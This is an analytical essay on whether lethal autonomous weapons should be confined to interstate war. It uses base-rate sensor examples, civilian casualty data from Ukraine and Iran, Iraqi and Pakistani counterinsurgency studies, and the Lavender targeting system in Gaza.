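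An unmanned target may also have people near it, such as a technician repairing a radar. Sparrow thought that proportionality, like distinction, required attackers to recognize the humanity of those they put at risk. A commander could probably do this before launching a weapon against one isolated radar, but not before sending it to search a whole province.

Nathan Wood, a philosopher at Ghent University, also objects only to lethal autonomous weapons. He grants for the sake of argument that robots will aim better than people and can take far greater risks. He concludes that they would then have little need to kill, so building them to do so would violate the ban on weapons that cause superfluous injury. This is a clever use of Arkin's premises, but it depends on very capable robots. A robot that can hit a soldier accurately may still be unable to disarm him safely. Lawyers also usually read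 the ban as a limit on kinds of injury, not as a duty to capture enemy soldiers.

Goose's practical objection still applies to weapons that are supposed to attack only unmanned equipment. Engineers who can program a weapon to target drones may also be able to program it to target crewed trucks, so a weapon that was originally harmless to people could become lethal after a software update.

### What better evidence could answer

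Testers could answer many of the objections about recognition, at least for particular missions, by measuring how often a machine mistook a fishing boat for a patrol vessel or fired at a warship that had stopped fighting. If the machine made fewer errors than a trained crew, and no group of civilians was worse off, it would meet the first of Simpson and Müller's conditions in that setting. Researchers could also test Sparrow's interpretation of public opinion by surveying people in several countries on whether they would still object to a robot that made fewer mistakes than soldiers.

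Whether armies will respect limits on use is also a factual question, but trials can't answer it. The evidence can come only from armies that already have the weapons, and Goose thought that by then it would be too late to withdraw them. Waiting for that evidence means accepting the risk he wanted to avoid.

Even with better evidence, legislators would still have to close gaps in legal liability. Evidence also could not show whether an army may knowingly accept a small number of wrongful deaths caused by machines because human soldiers would cause more. A machine that never harmed a civilian would remove that problem, but Sparrow's original objection would remain because it also concerns what an attacker owes to enemy soldiers.

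## Does interstate war keep autonomous weapons away from civilians?

Arkin recommended interstate war because he expected autonomous weapons to meet fewer civilians there. Unlike Sparrow's argument from respect, this is an empirical claim, and the recent wars in Ukraine and Iran provide some evidence. A short calculation helps interpret that evidence, because how often a weapon targets the wrong person depends on both who is in front of it and how good its sensor is.

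### One sensor in three places

Suppose a weapon's sensor flags 95 percent of the fighters it sees and wrongly flags 1 percent of the civilians. These numbers are illustrative and probably overstate the sensor's accuracy.

An army first sends the weapon over an evacuated trench sector with 90 enemy soldiers and 10 civilians who stayed behind. On average, it flags 0.95 × 90 = 85.5 soldiers and 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 civilians. Soldiers therefore make up 85.5 of the 85.6 people flagged, or more than 99 percent.

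In a village of 1,000 residents, 10 of whom are insurgents, the same sensor flags on average 9.5 insurgents and 0.01 × 990 = 9.9 civilians. Only about 49 percent of those flagged are insurgents, although the sensor's error rates haven't changed. In practice it would probably do worse, since insurgents don't wear uniforms. If that raised the false-positive rate to 10 percent, the sensor would flag 99 civilians, and only about 9 percent of those flagged would be insurgents.

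Suppose two armies are fighting over a town that holds 90 enemy soldiers and 900 civilians. On average, the sensor flags 85.5 soldiers and 9 civilians.

| Place | Fighters | Civilians | False rate | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuated trench sector | 90 | 10 | 1% | 85.5 | 0.1 | over 99% |
| Village with insurgents | 10 | 990 | 1% | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
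| Same village, no uniforms to go by | 10 | 990 | 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
| Contested town | 90 | 900 | 1% | 85.5 | 9 | 90% |

With F fighters and C civilians, the odds that a flagged person is a fighter are (0.95 ÷ false rate) × (F ÷ C). The first factor depends on how visibly fighters differ from everyone else, and the second is the ratio of fighters to civilians. The type of war affects the odds only through these factors, but it often changes them, because soldiers usually wear uniforms and civilians often flee the front. If smoke and heavy winter coats raised the false rate in the town to 10 percent, though, only 49 percent of the people flagged there would be soldiers, the same share as in the village with the better sensor.

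The weapon would wrongly flag one percent of the town's 900 civilians, or nine people, however many soldiers were there. Arkin wanted fewer dead civilians, so those nine should worry him even though 90 percent of the flags are correct. In his favour, the weapon would wrongly flag about one civilian for every ten soldiers in the town, compared with about one for every insurgent in the village.

The example counts each person once, but a drone circling a town might see the same people many times. If each sighting carried an independent 1 percent chance of error, a resident seen 20 times would have an 18 percent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. The real figure would probably be lower because the sensor would tend to make the same mistakes about the same people, but an error rate measured on single images could still badly understate the danger to someone living under the drone's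 route. The example also leaves out wounded and surrendering soldiers and anyone standing next to a correctly identified target.

### Drones near the front in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is about as close as any recent conflict to the high-intensity interstate war Arkin had in mind. Two regular armies face each other along a long front with tanks, artillery and enormous numbers of small, short-range drones that drop explosives on a target or dive into it. Most of the drones that harm civilians are "first-person-view" drones, which a pilot steers using live video.

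UN human rights monitors recorded at least 372 civilian deaths and 1,981 injuries from all weapons in Ukraine in October 2026, 95 percent more casualties than a year earlier, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). Short-range drones killed 68 civilians and injured 380, together 19 percent of all casualties, according to a Bulgarian news report, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026).

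July had been worse, with short-range drones killing 111 civilians and injuring 710, their highest monthly toll of the war, according to Frontliner's *The drone sees its target* (2026). That was three times the casualties in February, when they killed 52 and injured 222, according to OHCHR's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the UN human rights office. Some of the later fall may be due to a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, across the river from the city of Kherson.

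In the first half of 2026, the drones killed 418 civilians and injured 2,437, according to UN data in Dengi.ua's *Drone and Missile Attacks* (2026). The monitors had verified only slightly more casualties from the invasion in February 2022 to April 2025, with at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured.

The figures for that longer period come from *Deadly Drones* (2025), by the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine. The mission's monitors visited front-line towns, interviewed survivors, witnesses, medical staff and local officials, and identified where Russian drones had filmed more than 100 videos in Kherson region. Pro-Russian channels had chosen which videos to post, so the footage is good evidence of what pilots could see but not of how often they attacked civilians. The monitors had no equivalent footage from Ukrainian drones in occupied territory or Russia, because nobody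 had published any.

The monitors' counts are minimums, especially for territory under Russian occupation. They had no access to that territory and lacked independent sources, so for October 2026 they could verify only 12 deaths and 18 injuries there, while Russian authorities publicly reported a total of at least 90 deaths and 306 injuries. The monitors had attributed 89 percent of the drone casualties up to April 2025 to Russian attacks on territory that Ukraine controlled. The true share may be somewhat lower, but the gap is so large that most of the casualties were very probably in Ukrainian-controlled territory.

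Most of these drones have human pilots, though a few follow pre-programmed routes and autonomous guidance is spreading, so the casualty figures are poor evidence of how well a machine would choose its targets. They are much better evidence about Arkin's premise, because an autonomous drone searching the same roads would have found the same people there. The monitors documented attacks on residents who were cycling to work, waiting for a bus, feeding their dogs, gathering hay or fishing.

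Evacuation had removed some civilians from danger, but unevenly, so a commander could not treat an evacuation order as proof that a village was empty. Children made up less than 2 percent of the casualties, probably in part because the authorities had ordered families with children to leave. People over 60 made up 34 percent, although they are a quarter of the population. Many older people could not afford to move, had difficulty walking or did not want to leave their land, and sometimes the women who cared for them stayed too. Others left and came back. In October 2024 a drone injured a 76-year-old woman and two neighbours who had evacuated and were driving back to their village in Kharkiv region to collect belongings.

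The monitors' data also suggest that pilots misidentified men more often than other civilians. Men made up about two-thirds of the casualties from short-range drones, compared with 50 to 55 percent of those from other weapons in Kherson region. The monitors thought pilots might have assumed that men were soldiers. The difference may also be due to where people were hit, since artillery and bombs often hit people at home, while pilots use drones to hunt people on roads and in fields, where men may spend more time. But a local official described a case that fits the monitors' explanation. A drone killed a 71-year-old man as he walked down the street, and the attackers later posted the video, claiming they had killed a Ukrainian soldier. If engineers trained a target-recognition program on footage labeled this way, it would probably learn to make the same mistake.

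Arkin could reasonably use much of this evidence to support his argument about soldiers. A 68-year-old man noticed a drone following his car near Kherson, so he got out, pulled at his grey hair to show his age and raised his hands. The pilot dropped a shell on him. The man survived, and his account suggests that the pilot saw him clearly without needing a better sensor. A robot that held its fire when someone raised his hands would have done better than this pilot. The monitors concluded that drone pilots had violated the rules on distinction and precautions, and that some attacks might be war crimes because the pilots had deliberately targeted civilians.

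Whether a robot would hold its fire depends on the army that programs it. In some of the Russian videos, pilots scanned a wide area and then appeared to attack the first moving vehicle they saw. An army could program thousands of machines to do the same, with the target profile "any vehicle moving in this area", even if autonomous weapons were limited to interstate war.

By 2025, technical advances had also extended the drones' range from about 10 kilometres to about 30, which put more towns within reach. The city of Kherson was on the front line, which ran along the Dnipro river, and about 55 percent of all verified drone casualties up to April 2025 occurred in the surrounding region. A weapon that patrols a strip 30 kilometres deep is likely to encounter a very different mix of people from one that covers a single trench.

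### Strikes on Iran

Most civilian casualties in Ukraine now come from long-range missiles and drones, often in cities far from the front. In such attacks, current information about a building usually matters more than a sensor's ability to recognize a soldier. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 opened with a severe failure to keep such information current.

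That morning two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian city of Minab, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Counts differ, and Iranian state media have given totals as high as 182.

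The school stood next to a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* found that guided weapons had hit the school building directly, along with 12 structures inside the compound. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, the school and the base shared one compound in 2013, but satellite images from 2016 showed a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school. The attackers therefore seem to have relied on information about ten years out of date.

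The role of AI is less certain. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that Pentagon investigators had blamed faulty intelligence, dated imagery and too much reliance on AI. They said some staff at US Central Command expected the Maven Smart System, the targeting software, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

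CNN's sources, also anonymous, said that the Pentagon's targeting systems did carry warnings about outdated records, but that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway to save time. An analyst had noticed that the site had changed, but the analyst's note was in a separate tool and never reached the official database that planners used for the strike list. Both accounts could be true, since some staff may have trusted the software too much while their superiors ignored its warnings. The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its own report, which it was still withholding in mid-October.

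None of these accounts suggests that an autonomous weapon was involved. People approved the target, and the missiles flew to it. But an autonomous weapon working from the same map would also have treated the school as part of a military base. Arkin's ethical governor could protect the cemetery in the funeral scenario only because someone had marked it on the map. His idea of a cruise missile that can call off its own attack is more promising here. Such a missile might have detected children in a playground, although it would have had trouble seeing them through a classroom roof.

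The speed of the campaign probably made the mistake more likely. The US hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming assault had left less time to finalise them. Central Command had also cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, though it later restored a handful of posts. Arkin recommended using autonomous weapons in "high-intensity" interstate war, but that intensity is partly why planners have too little time to check their information.

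In September 2026 a UN-backed fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes. The two attacks killed at least 178 civilians, according to 444's *Az ENSZ szakértői szerint háborús bűnöket követhetett el az amerikai hadsereg Iránban* (2026). "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than proof in a criminal trial, and the mission's report is not binding.

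The head of a UN investigation also called a 2025 Israeli air strike on an Iranian prison a war crime (Farge, 2026, *UN report says Israeli airstrike on Iran prison is a war crime*). Amnesty International (2026) called for an independent investigation of US and Israeli attacks in March that killed and injured dozens of civilians in densely populated parts of Tehran.

Investigators examined these strikes because civilians had died, so the cases cannot show what proportion of all strikes went wrong. But they show that in a war between states, schools, prisons and crowded neighbourhoods can come under attack within hours, even when the attackers have excellent sensors and plenty of precision weapons.

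Regular forces may also move in among civilians. Before the war, the US Army moved one of its operations centres from a base in Kuwait to Port Shuaiba, a working commercial seaport, to spread out troops whom Iran might attack. Commanders had assessed the port "as a deterrent to Iran targeting it", according to an Army review reported in The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). On 1 March an Iranian drone hit the operations centre and killed six soldiers.

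The command post was a rectangular building with wooden sides, and it would have been hard to distinguish from an ordinary port office by using a target profile. The people inside were uniformed members of a state's armed forces, but a sensor viewing the roof could not have detected their uniforms. As missiles and drones improve, armies will have stronger reasons to leave their large bases, and more military targets may look like civilian buildings.

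### Where civilians are rare

Air defence is probably the best case for autonomous weapons in interstate war. In one night in early June 2026, Russia launched 656 long-range drones and 73 missiles at Ukraine. Ukrainian authorities said 33 drones and 33 missiles got through, so about 91 percent did not. The attack still killed at least 22 civilians and injured 145, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Civilian casualty figures in 2026 are approximately 20% higher* (2026).

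People would struggle to approve hundreds of interceptions one at a time. They also have less need to, because Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022. Almost any unidentified aircraft heading for Kyiv during such a raid is a weapon with nobody on board, so C in the formula above is close to zero. A gun that fires at a decoy mostly wastes ammunition, while a drone it misses may hit an apartment block. The defences at Port Shuaiba failed by missing a target. The Army's report said allied forces intercepted most of the incoming Iranian strikes but did not detect the drone that hit the command post, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*.

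Even so, air defence endangers some civilians. Wreckage from an intercepted drone can fall on people, and the weapon can hit friendly aircraft with crews aboard. The worst danger is that it will mistake an airliner for an attacker, a single error that can kill hundreds of people even though civilian aircraft may be a tiny fraction of what a radar detects. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew made the decision to fire, so the case isn't evidence against machines in particular. But the ship was defending itself at sea in a clash between two states, a setting that supporters of autonomous weapons often consider safe. An autonomous weapon would have been far safer there if no airliners had been crossing the area.

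The open sea and the empty deserts that Schmitt had in mind are likewise safe only if the commander has a good idea of who is passing through. This is easiest to know underwater, where there is little civilian traffic.

Evacuating the front line does less to keep autonomous weapons away from civilians than it first appears to. There may be almost no civilians between two trench systems, but there are often some in the villages a few kilometres behind. Evacuation also puts people on the roads. Frontliner pointed out that anyone leaving a dangerous village must first cross ground within reach of short-range drones, and the UN monitors documented attacks on clearly marked evacuation convoys. If an army switched on an autonomous weapon as soon as the evacuation order went out, the weapon might attack civilians when they were easiest to mistake for a military column.

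### War type or population density

Even if interstate wars do not spare civilians, Arkin could argue that autonomous weapons would do less harm there on average than in counterinsurgencies, because soldiers and their equipment are easier to recognize than insurgents. The example of the contested town supports this argument, since the sensor made one-tenth as many mistakes per fighter found there as it did in the village. The argument is plausible for real wars too, but the figures from Ukraine cannot confirm it. They include civilian casualties but not the number of attacks on soldiers, and a fair comparison would also need similar data on the same weapons in a counterinsurgency.

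He could also argue that the type of war is easier to verify. Almost anyone can tell that Russia and Ukraine are at war, but very few people know how many civilians are in a particular village at a given time. The army that wants to attack holds much of that information, and it can be out of date within hours. If a rule mentions only interstate war, military lawyers can check compliance months in advance, and foreign governments can see when someone breaks it.

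These are good reasons, though an average may not show where the harm occurs. If the army in the example used its weapon in both the trench sector and the contested town, it would flag 171 soldiers and 9.1 civilians, so 95 percent of the people flagged would be soldiers. But nine of the 9.1 civilians would be in the town. Limiting the weapon to interstate war would not prevent any of these mistakes. If the army kept the weapon out of the town, it would avoid about 99 percent of them but flag half as many soldiers.

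Even a low error rate can produce many casualties if an army attacks often enough. Ukraine's defence ministry bought 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024. If an army used that many autonomous drones in a year and one in a thousand wrongly attacked a civilian, there would be 1,500 such attacks. A small counterinsurgency campaign with a much higher error rate might harm fewer people. Comparing error rates is therefore not enough to determine which use would kill more civilians, though this does not make counterinsurgency the better place for the weapons.

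The type of war is easier to verify than the presence of civilians, but the difference is smaller than it looks. Governments can dispute what kind of war they are in, as the cases of occupied Iraq and Libya suggest, and it is sometimes possible to find out whether civilians are present. At Minab, satellite images had shown the fence for years, and an analyst had noticed the change. Even if planners didn't know how many children were there, a rule requiring them to refuse a target when their information was old would have given them a clear reason to stop.

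A limit based on population density would need a numerical threshold and recent information. With the example's sensor, civilians would be about 1 percent of the people flagged if there were as many civilians as soldiers, and about 10 percent if there were ten civilians for every soldier. A commander could set a maximum civilian share but would also need to cap the total number of civilians in the area, because even a small share of a large population can mean many deaths. Both limits would have to be stricter if the sensor flagged a larger share of civilians, for example in fog or when soldiers stopped wearing recognizable uniforms.

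This kind of limit gives commanders who want to use a weapon a reason to declare an area empty, and they may then assume that anyone still moving there is an enemy. That assumption may work in the Korean DMZ, where a fence keeps most people out, but it would have been disastrous for the pensioners around Kherson. It would be safer to treat an area as populated until recent surveillance shows otherwise, and to let that finding expire after a few hours.

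Of the two limits, population density would probably prevent more deaths, because it applies to the contested town as well as the village. A government could also use both, with the type of war as a rough outer boundary that other countries can check. That boundary makes most sense for weapons that attack people, since soldiers in interstate wars usually wear uniforms. It adds very little for a gun that shoots down rockets, because a rocket is the same target whether a state or an armed group fired it.

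## Should counterinsurgency be off limits?

Arkin wanted to keep autonomous weapons out of counterinsurgency because they would meet more civilians there. Another argument for the exclusion is that even lawful attacks by machines might strengthen an insurgency, which is a strategic concern. But the exclusion fits awkwardly with the rest of his case, since much of his evidence that soldiers behave badly comes from a counterinsurgency.

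### Just weapons in the wrong war

In *Robots as Weapons in Just Wars*, the political scientist Marcus Schulzke (2011) argued that robots make mistakes but can show at least as much restraint as soldiers, because they are free of most of the impairments that cloud soldiers' judgment. He thought their use could be just if engineers programmed them to attack only the most clearly hostile targets. But he cautioned against using them in counterinsurgency, because they might alienate people in the contested area and escalate the fighting. His "robots" included remotely controlled drones, so his warning was not only about autonomy.

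People might turn against an army because its robots kill their neighbours, or they might resent armed machines in their streets even if they never hurt anyone innocent. If only the deaths matter, a robot that killed fewer civilians than human soldiers do would help the government, and Schulzke's warning would become an argument for using it. If people resent the machines themselves, better sensors won't reduce that resentment much.

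American doctrine at the time also warned that force could backfire. The U.S. Army and Marine Corps' *Counterinsurgency* (2006), a field manual written during the Iraq war, lists "paradoxes" for commanders, including that using more force is sometimes less effective. An extract from the University of Chicago Press adds that this does not apply when the enemy is "coming over the barricades", and that commanders should not treat the paradoxes as a checklist. A later edition, excerpted by the Federation of American Scientists, gives a general rule: "do not create more enemies than you eliminate with your action".

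Another of the paradoxes is that an army can become less secure by protecting its own troops too much, because soldiers who stay in their compounds lose touch with the people and appear afraid. This is more awkward for supporters of robots, since robots that patrolled in place of soldiers could have the same effect. Arkin's requirement that robots work alongside soldiers would partly avoid this problem, but it would also give up some of the protection that makes robots attractive to armies.

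### Civilian deaths and later attacks

There is fairly good evidence from Iraq that killing civilians leads to more insurgent attacks. In *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro compared Iraq's 104 districts week by week from February 2004 to February 2009. They got counts of civilian deaths from Iraq Body Count, a non-profit that compiles them from media reports, hospitals and morgues, and records of 168,730 insurgent attacks from US-led Coalition forces.

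Heavy fighting causes both civilian deaths and further attacks, so a correlation between the two would prove little. Condra and Shapiro relied instead on chance, since whether a stray bullet kills someone depends partly on who happens to be walking past a window. They looked at changes from one week to the next, then separately compared weeks in districts with similar recent histories of violence.

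In the second comparison, each additional civilian killed by the Coalition predicted about 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 residents in the following week. The median incident killed two civilians, and an average district had about 277,000 residents, so a typical incident predicted roughly 0.9 extra attacks (0.16 × 2 × 2.77). The increase lasted two to five weeks. When insurgents killed civilians while attacking troops, later attacks tended to fall, but this result was weaker.

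The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Condra and Shapiro's main regression put the figure at 0.0027 per civilian killed, about sixty times smaller, which would mean only 0.015 extra attacks after the same incident. The two methods use different samples, and Condra and Shapiro warn that the results should not be expected to match exactly, but the gap is still very large. The effect also appeared only in the more urban half of the districts. Condra and Shapiro write in their abstract that there was no such reaction in ethnically mixed districts, but their tables show one.

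They think attacks increased because insurgents can operate only as long as their neighbours don't report them, and people are less willing to report them to an army that has just killed civilians. The extra attacks were mostly shootings and roadside bombs, which a tip can prevent more easily than a rocket fired from far away. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) provides more direct evidence. It used newly declassified records of tips to Coalition forces and found that the number of tips fell after those forces inadvertently killed civilians.

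This matters a great deal when a machine has to classify the armed man on the path outside the village. The camera can't show whether he is a herder or an insurgent, but his neighbours may know. If the weapon kills a herder by mistake, the neighbours may stop talking, and the next decision will rest on worse information. A patrol that shoots the wrong man can have the same effect, but an army with many autonomous weapons could make such mistakes in many villages before anyone noticed that people had stopped giving tips.

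Related work on Afghanistan found a similar pattern. In a 2010 talk that RFE/RL reported, Shapiro said that avoiding two incidents with civilian casualties meant one fewer attack in an average-sized district over the next six weeks. In Helmand province, he said, avoiding ten average incidents meant six fewer attacks and one fewer American casualty.

### Drone strikes in Pakistan

Evidence from Pakistan's tribal areas points the other way. In *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan*, Johnston and Sarbahi studied seven districts along the Afghan border from January 2007 to September 2011. They controlled for lasting differences between districts and for events that affected the whole region in a given week. They argued that the exact week of a strike depended partly on chance, since clouds, a shortage of drones or an official's schedule could delay it.

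Militants carried out an average of 0.88 attacks a week in each district, but 0.68 in weeks with a drone strike. Their attacks also killed and injured fewer people in those weeks. Violence in neighbouring areas fell slightly too, which suggests that the militants had not simply moved there. But Johnston and Sarbahi found no basis for concluding that the effect lasted beyond the week of the strike. They also had no data to test whether strikes helped militants recruit, and a group could attack less for a week yet still gain members over the following year.

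Other researchers have reached conflicting conclusions about the same campaign. In *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, a discussion paper covering 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016, Mahmood and Jetter (2019) used wind to estimate the strikes' effect on terrorism. Drones fly less often in strong wind, and wind probably has little direct effect on terrorism, so if attacks are rarer after windy days, the drop in drone strikes may be the reason. They concluded that strikes caused 16 percent of all terrorist attacks in Pakistan and led to 2,964 deaths. They also found more anti-American protests and more searches for extremist material after strikes.

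Some of their numbers are hard to reconcile. They estimate that one strike caused more than four extra attacks a day for a week, or at least 28. For 420 strikes this would be nearly 12,000 attacks, and if those were 16 percent of all attacks, Pakistan would have had more than 70,000 in eleven years. The effects of strikes close together may overlap, which would lower these totals, but the size of the effect deserves some scepticism.

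Mir's *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited* found that drone strikes weakened the targeted groups from 2004 to 2014, even though they harmed civilians. Walsh's *The drawbacks of drones* argues that drones kill fewer civilians than other kinds of force but push militants to move their operations into cities. If both are right, a drone campaign can weaken an armed group while moving some of the danger to places where more civilians live.

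The results from Iraq and Pakistan don't directly contradict each other. Condra and Shapiro measured what happened after civilian deaths, while Johnston and Sarbahi measured what happened after drone strikes, regardless of who died. The studies also counted different attacks, mainly those against troops in Iraq and those against civilians in Pakistan. A strike might disrupt a militant group for a week but, if it killed bystanders, also make people less willing to help the government. Johnston and Sarbahi report that Jason Lyall found more insurgent attacks after air strikes in Afghanistan. The result for drone strikes alone was not statistically significant in five of his six models.

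None of this research studied autonomous weapons. People chose the targets in Pakistan, and in Iraq most of the Coalition's weapons were ordinary guns and bombs, so the studies can't show how villagers would react to a machine that selected its own targets. Villagers might blame the government more because no soldier had looked at the victim, or less because they saw the death as a malfunction. The research supports avoiding civilian deaths, at least in Iraq's cities. It supports excluding autonomous weapons only if they would kill more civilians than the alternative or anger people more for each death.

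### The survey from Iraq

Arkin's best evidence that soldiers break the rules is a 2006 US Army mental health survey, which 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq answered anonymously. *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released* (Harben, 2007) reports that the Army's mental health team was examining ethics for the first time, at the request of commanders who wanted to improve training. By then the war in Iraq was a counterinsurgency. The Army medical textbook *Combat and Operational Behavioral Health* describes door-to-door fighting in cities against a "largely unseen guerilla force".

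The slides for a 2014 talk by Arkin (2014), in *Ethical Restraint of Lethal Autonomous Robotic Systems*, list the results he considered most important. Besides the answers about dignity and about reporting a comrade who killed a civilian, they include:

| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Had hit or kicked a civilian, or damaged property, when it was not necessary | about 10% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% |
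| Said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission | just under 10% |
| Would report a comrade for needlessly damaging private property | 43% of soldiers, 30% of marines |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% of soldiers, 31% of marines |

More than a third also thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade or to get important information about insurgents. Mistreatment was more common among angry troops, and troops who had lost a team member committed more violations. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reported that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to have hit or kicked a civilian. These results fit Arkin's view that fear, grief and anger lead people to commit abuses.

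The Pentagon presented the survey more favourably. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* said that troops who had such thoughts had not acted on them, and credited leadership and training. She may have been referring only to torture. Her statement is hard to apply to the whole survey, since about one in ten respondents admitted to mistreating civilians or their property. The true share could be higher, because people tend to under-report their misconduct even anonymously.

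The survey had no matching sample of troops in an interstate war, so it can't show that counterinsurgency makes soldiers behave worse. It probably does, since troops who can't identify their enemy may begin to suspect everyone. But Russian drone pilots near Kherson have attacked obvious civilians in an interstate war too.

### A tension in Arkin's case

In his 2013 essay, Arkin hoped to use robots particularly where soldiers had a "greater tendency or opportunity" to break the law. In his 2014 slides, he wrote that the technology belongs "at the point where both war crimes and human error occur". On the evidence he chose, the streets of Iraq in 2006 were such a place, yet he ruled out counterinsurgency in the same slides.

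His choice of missions makes the tension worse. In his slides, he recommends room clearing and countersniper operations, both routine in Iraq's cities, just above the words "Not counterinsurgency". Of the four scenarios the slides list for testing his software, the funeral and the Apache attack come from campaigns against insurgents, the urban sniper could appear in either kind of war, and only the DMZ sentry clearly belongs to a confrontation between states.

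The scenarios may have been just a convenient way to test software, since Afghanistan and Iraq were the wars American researchers had footage from. Arkin could also, without contradiction, oppose using robots in counterinsurgency now and still want them there eventually, although he did not say what would have to change first.

Excluding counterinsurgency gives up much of the benefit Arkin promised. If soldiers are most likely to commit abuses in counterinsurgencies, and robots would commit fewer, then keeping robots out leaves civilians at greater risk. A supporter of Arkin's general argument could reasonably ask why villagers in Iraq deserved less protection than people in an interstate war such as the one in Ukraine.

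### Need and competence

The best reply is that soldiers' poor record in counterinsurgency is a good reason to look for a solution there, but it isn't evidence that robots are one. Suppose, using invented figures, that soldiers in a trench sector wrongly shoot 1 in every 1,000 civilians they meet, and a robot would shoot 0.5. In a village full of insurgents, soldiers wrongly shoot 4 in every 1,000, and the robot would shoot 8. The robot could then halve civilian deaths in the trench sector but double them in the village, where the need for improvement is greater.

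Some conditions that lead soldiers to commit abuses would also make it harder for a robot to identify targets. Arkin's list of explanations for war crimes includes "no clearly defined enemy", which is as much a problem for a target profile as for a soldier. In the earlier example of one sensor in three places, half the people flagged in the village were civilians, even before the lack of uniforms made the sensor less accurate.

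Much of the misconduct in the survey also had little to do with choosing targets. Soldiers hit and kicked people and broke their belongings, in most cases presumably while searching homes or questioning suspects. An autonomous weapon doesn't do that work, so soldiers would still have to enter the homes. The Department of Defense's *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), a report to Congress, included plans for better training in battlefield ethics, which would address more of this behaviour than a better weapon would.

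Countersniper work is probably the strongest candidate for an exception. A sniper's shots are good evidence that he is a lawful target, so firing back fits Schulzke's rule of attacking only the most clearly hostile targets. But he might belong to a friendly militia and have mistaken the soldiers for insurgents, or a family might be in the next room. The robot could also wait, find cover for the soldiers or send the sniper's position to its operator. None of these options requires the robot to select the target itself, which weakens the case for letting it do so.

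### Machines that help prevent mistakes

Many civilian deaths in counterinsurgency result from mistakes rather than hatred or revenge. Larry Lewis, an analyst at the American research organization CNA, helped lead a US military study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan and has since examined many individual incidents. He found that a leading cause was misidentification, in which troops believed the civilians they were attacking were fighters.

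In February 2010, the crew of an American Predator drone spent hours watching three vehicles in Afghanistan's Uruzgan province and reported that the passengers appeared to be insurgents. Helicopters then attacked the vehicles, killing as many as 23 civilians. The Predator crew were in no danger, so self-preservation can't explain their mistake. They seem to have interpreted what they saw to fit what they expected, a failing Arkin called scenario fulfillment.

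Distance from the fighting does not seem to prevent such errors. Lewis and Sarah Holewinski reported in *Changing of the Guard* (2013) that drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely per engagement to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The underlying study was classified, so outsiders could not check whether drones had flown harder missions. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that a calm operator, or a machine without emotions, will identify people correctly.

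Lewis thinks artificial intelligence could help. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), he and Andrew Ilachinski proposed software that would alert operators when civilians entered a target area after planners had estimated the likely harm. Other software could recognize protected symbols, or warn that the car on the screen might not be the one the crew had been following. These tools address specific mistakes people have made repeatedly, and they don't require a machine to work out whether a stranger is an insurgent.

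The tools also fail more safely than an autonomous weapon. If the software wrongly reports a child near the target, the crew may lose a chance to attack. If it misses a real child, the crew are usually no worse off than without it, provided they keep looking for themselves. The benefit depends on commanders taking warnings seriously, and according to some accounts they did not do so before the strike on the school in Minab.

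An army could use all of this software in a counterinsurgency without fielding any autonomous weapons. That removes much of the tension in Arkin's case, because machines could still help where soldiers make the most mistakes, even if autonomous weapons were excluded from counterinsurgency. Arkin had already suggested a weapon that decides when not to fire, and Lewis's proposals extend that idea to the people who choose the targets.

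### Lavender and the limits of an exclusion

Lavender, which the Israeli military used in Gaza, is the nearest recent example of software identifying suspected fighters among a population. It recommends people as possible targets but does not attack them, so it is not an autonomous weapon. The war that began in October 2023 was also not a typical counterinsurgency, since Hamas governed Gaza and Israel attacked it with the full force of a modern army. But Hamas fighters lived among more than two million civilians and often wore ordinary clothes, so identifying them was much the same problem as in a counterinsurgency.

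Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that a check had found errors in about 10 percent of a sample. Some of those marked were police or civil defence workers, relatives of militants, or people who had been given a militant's old phone. Officers said they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, before authorizing a strike, often on his home.

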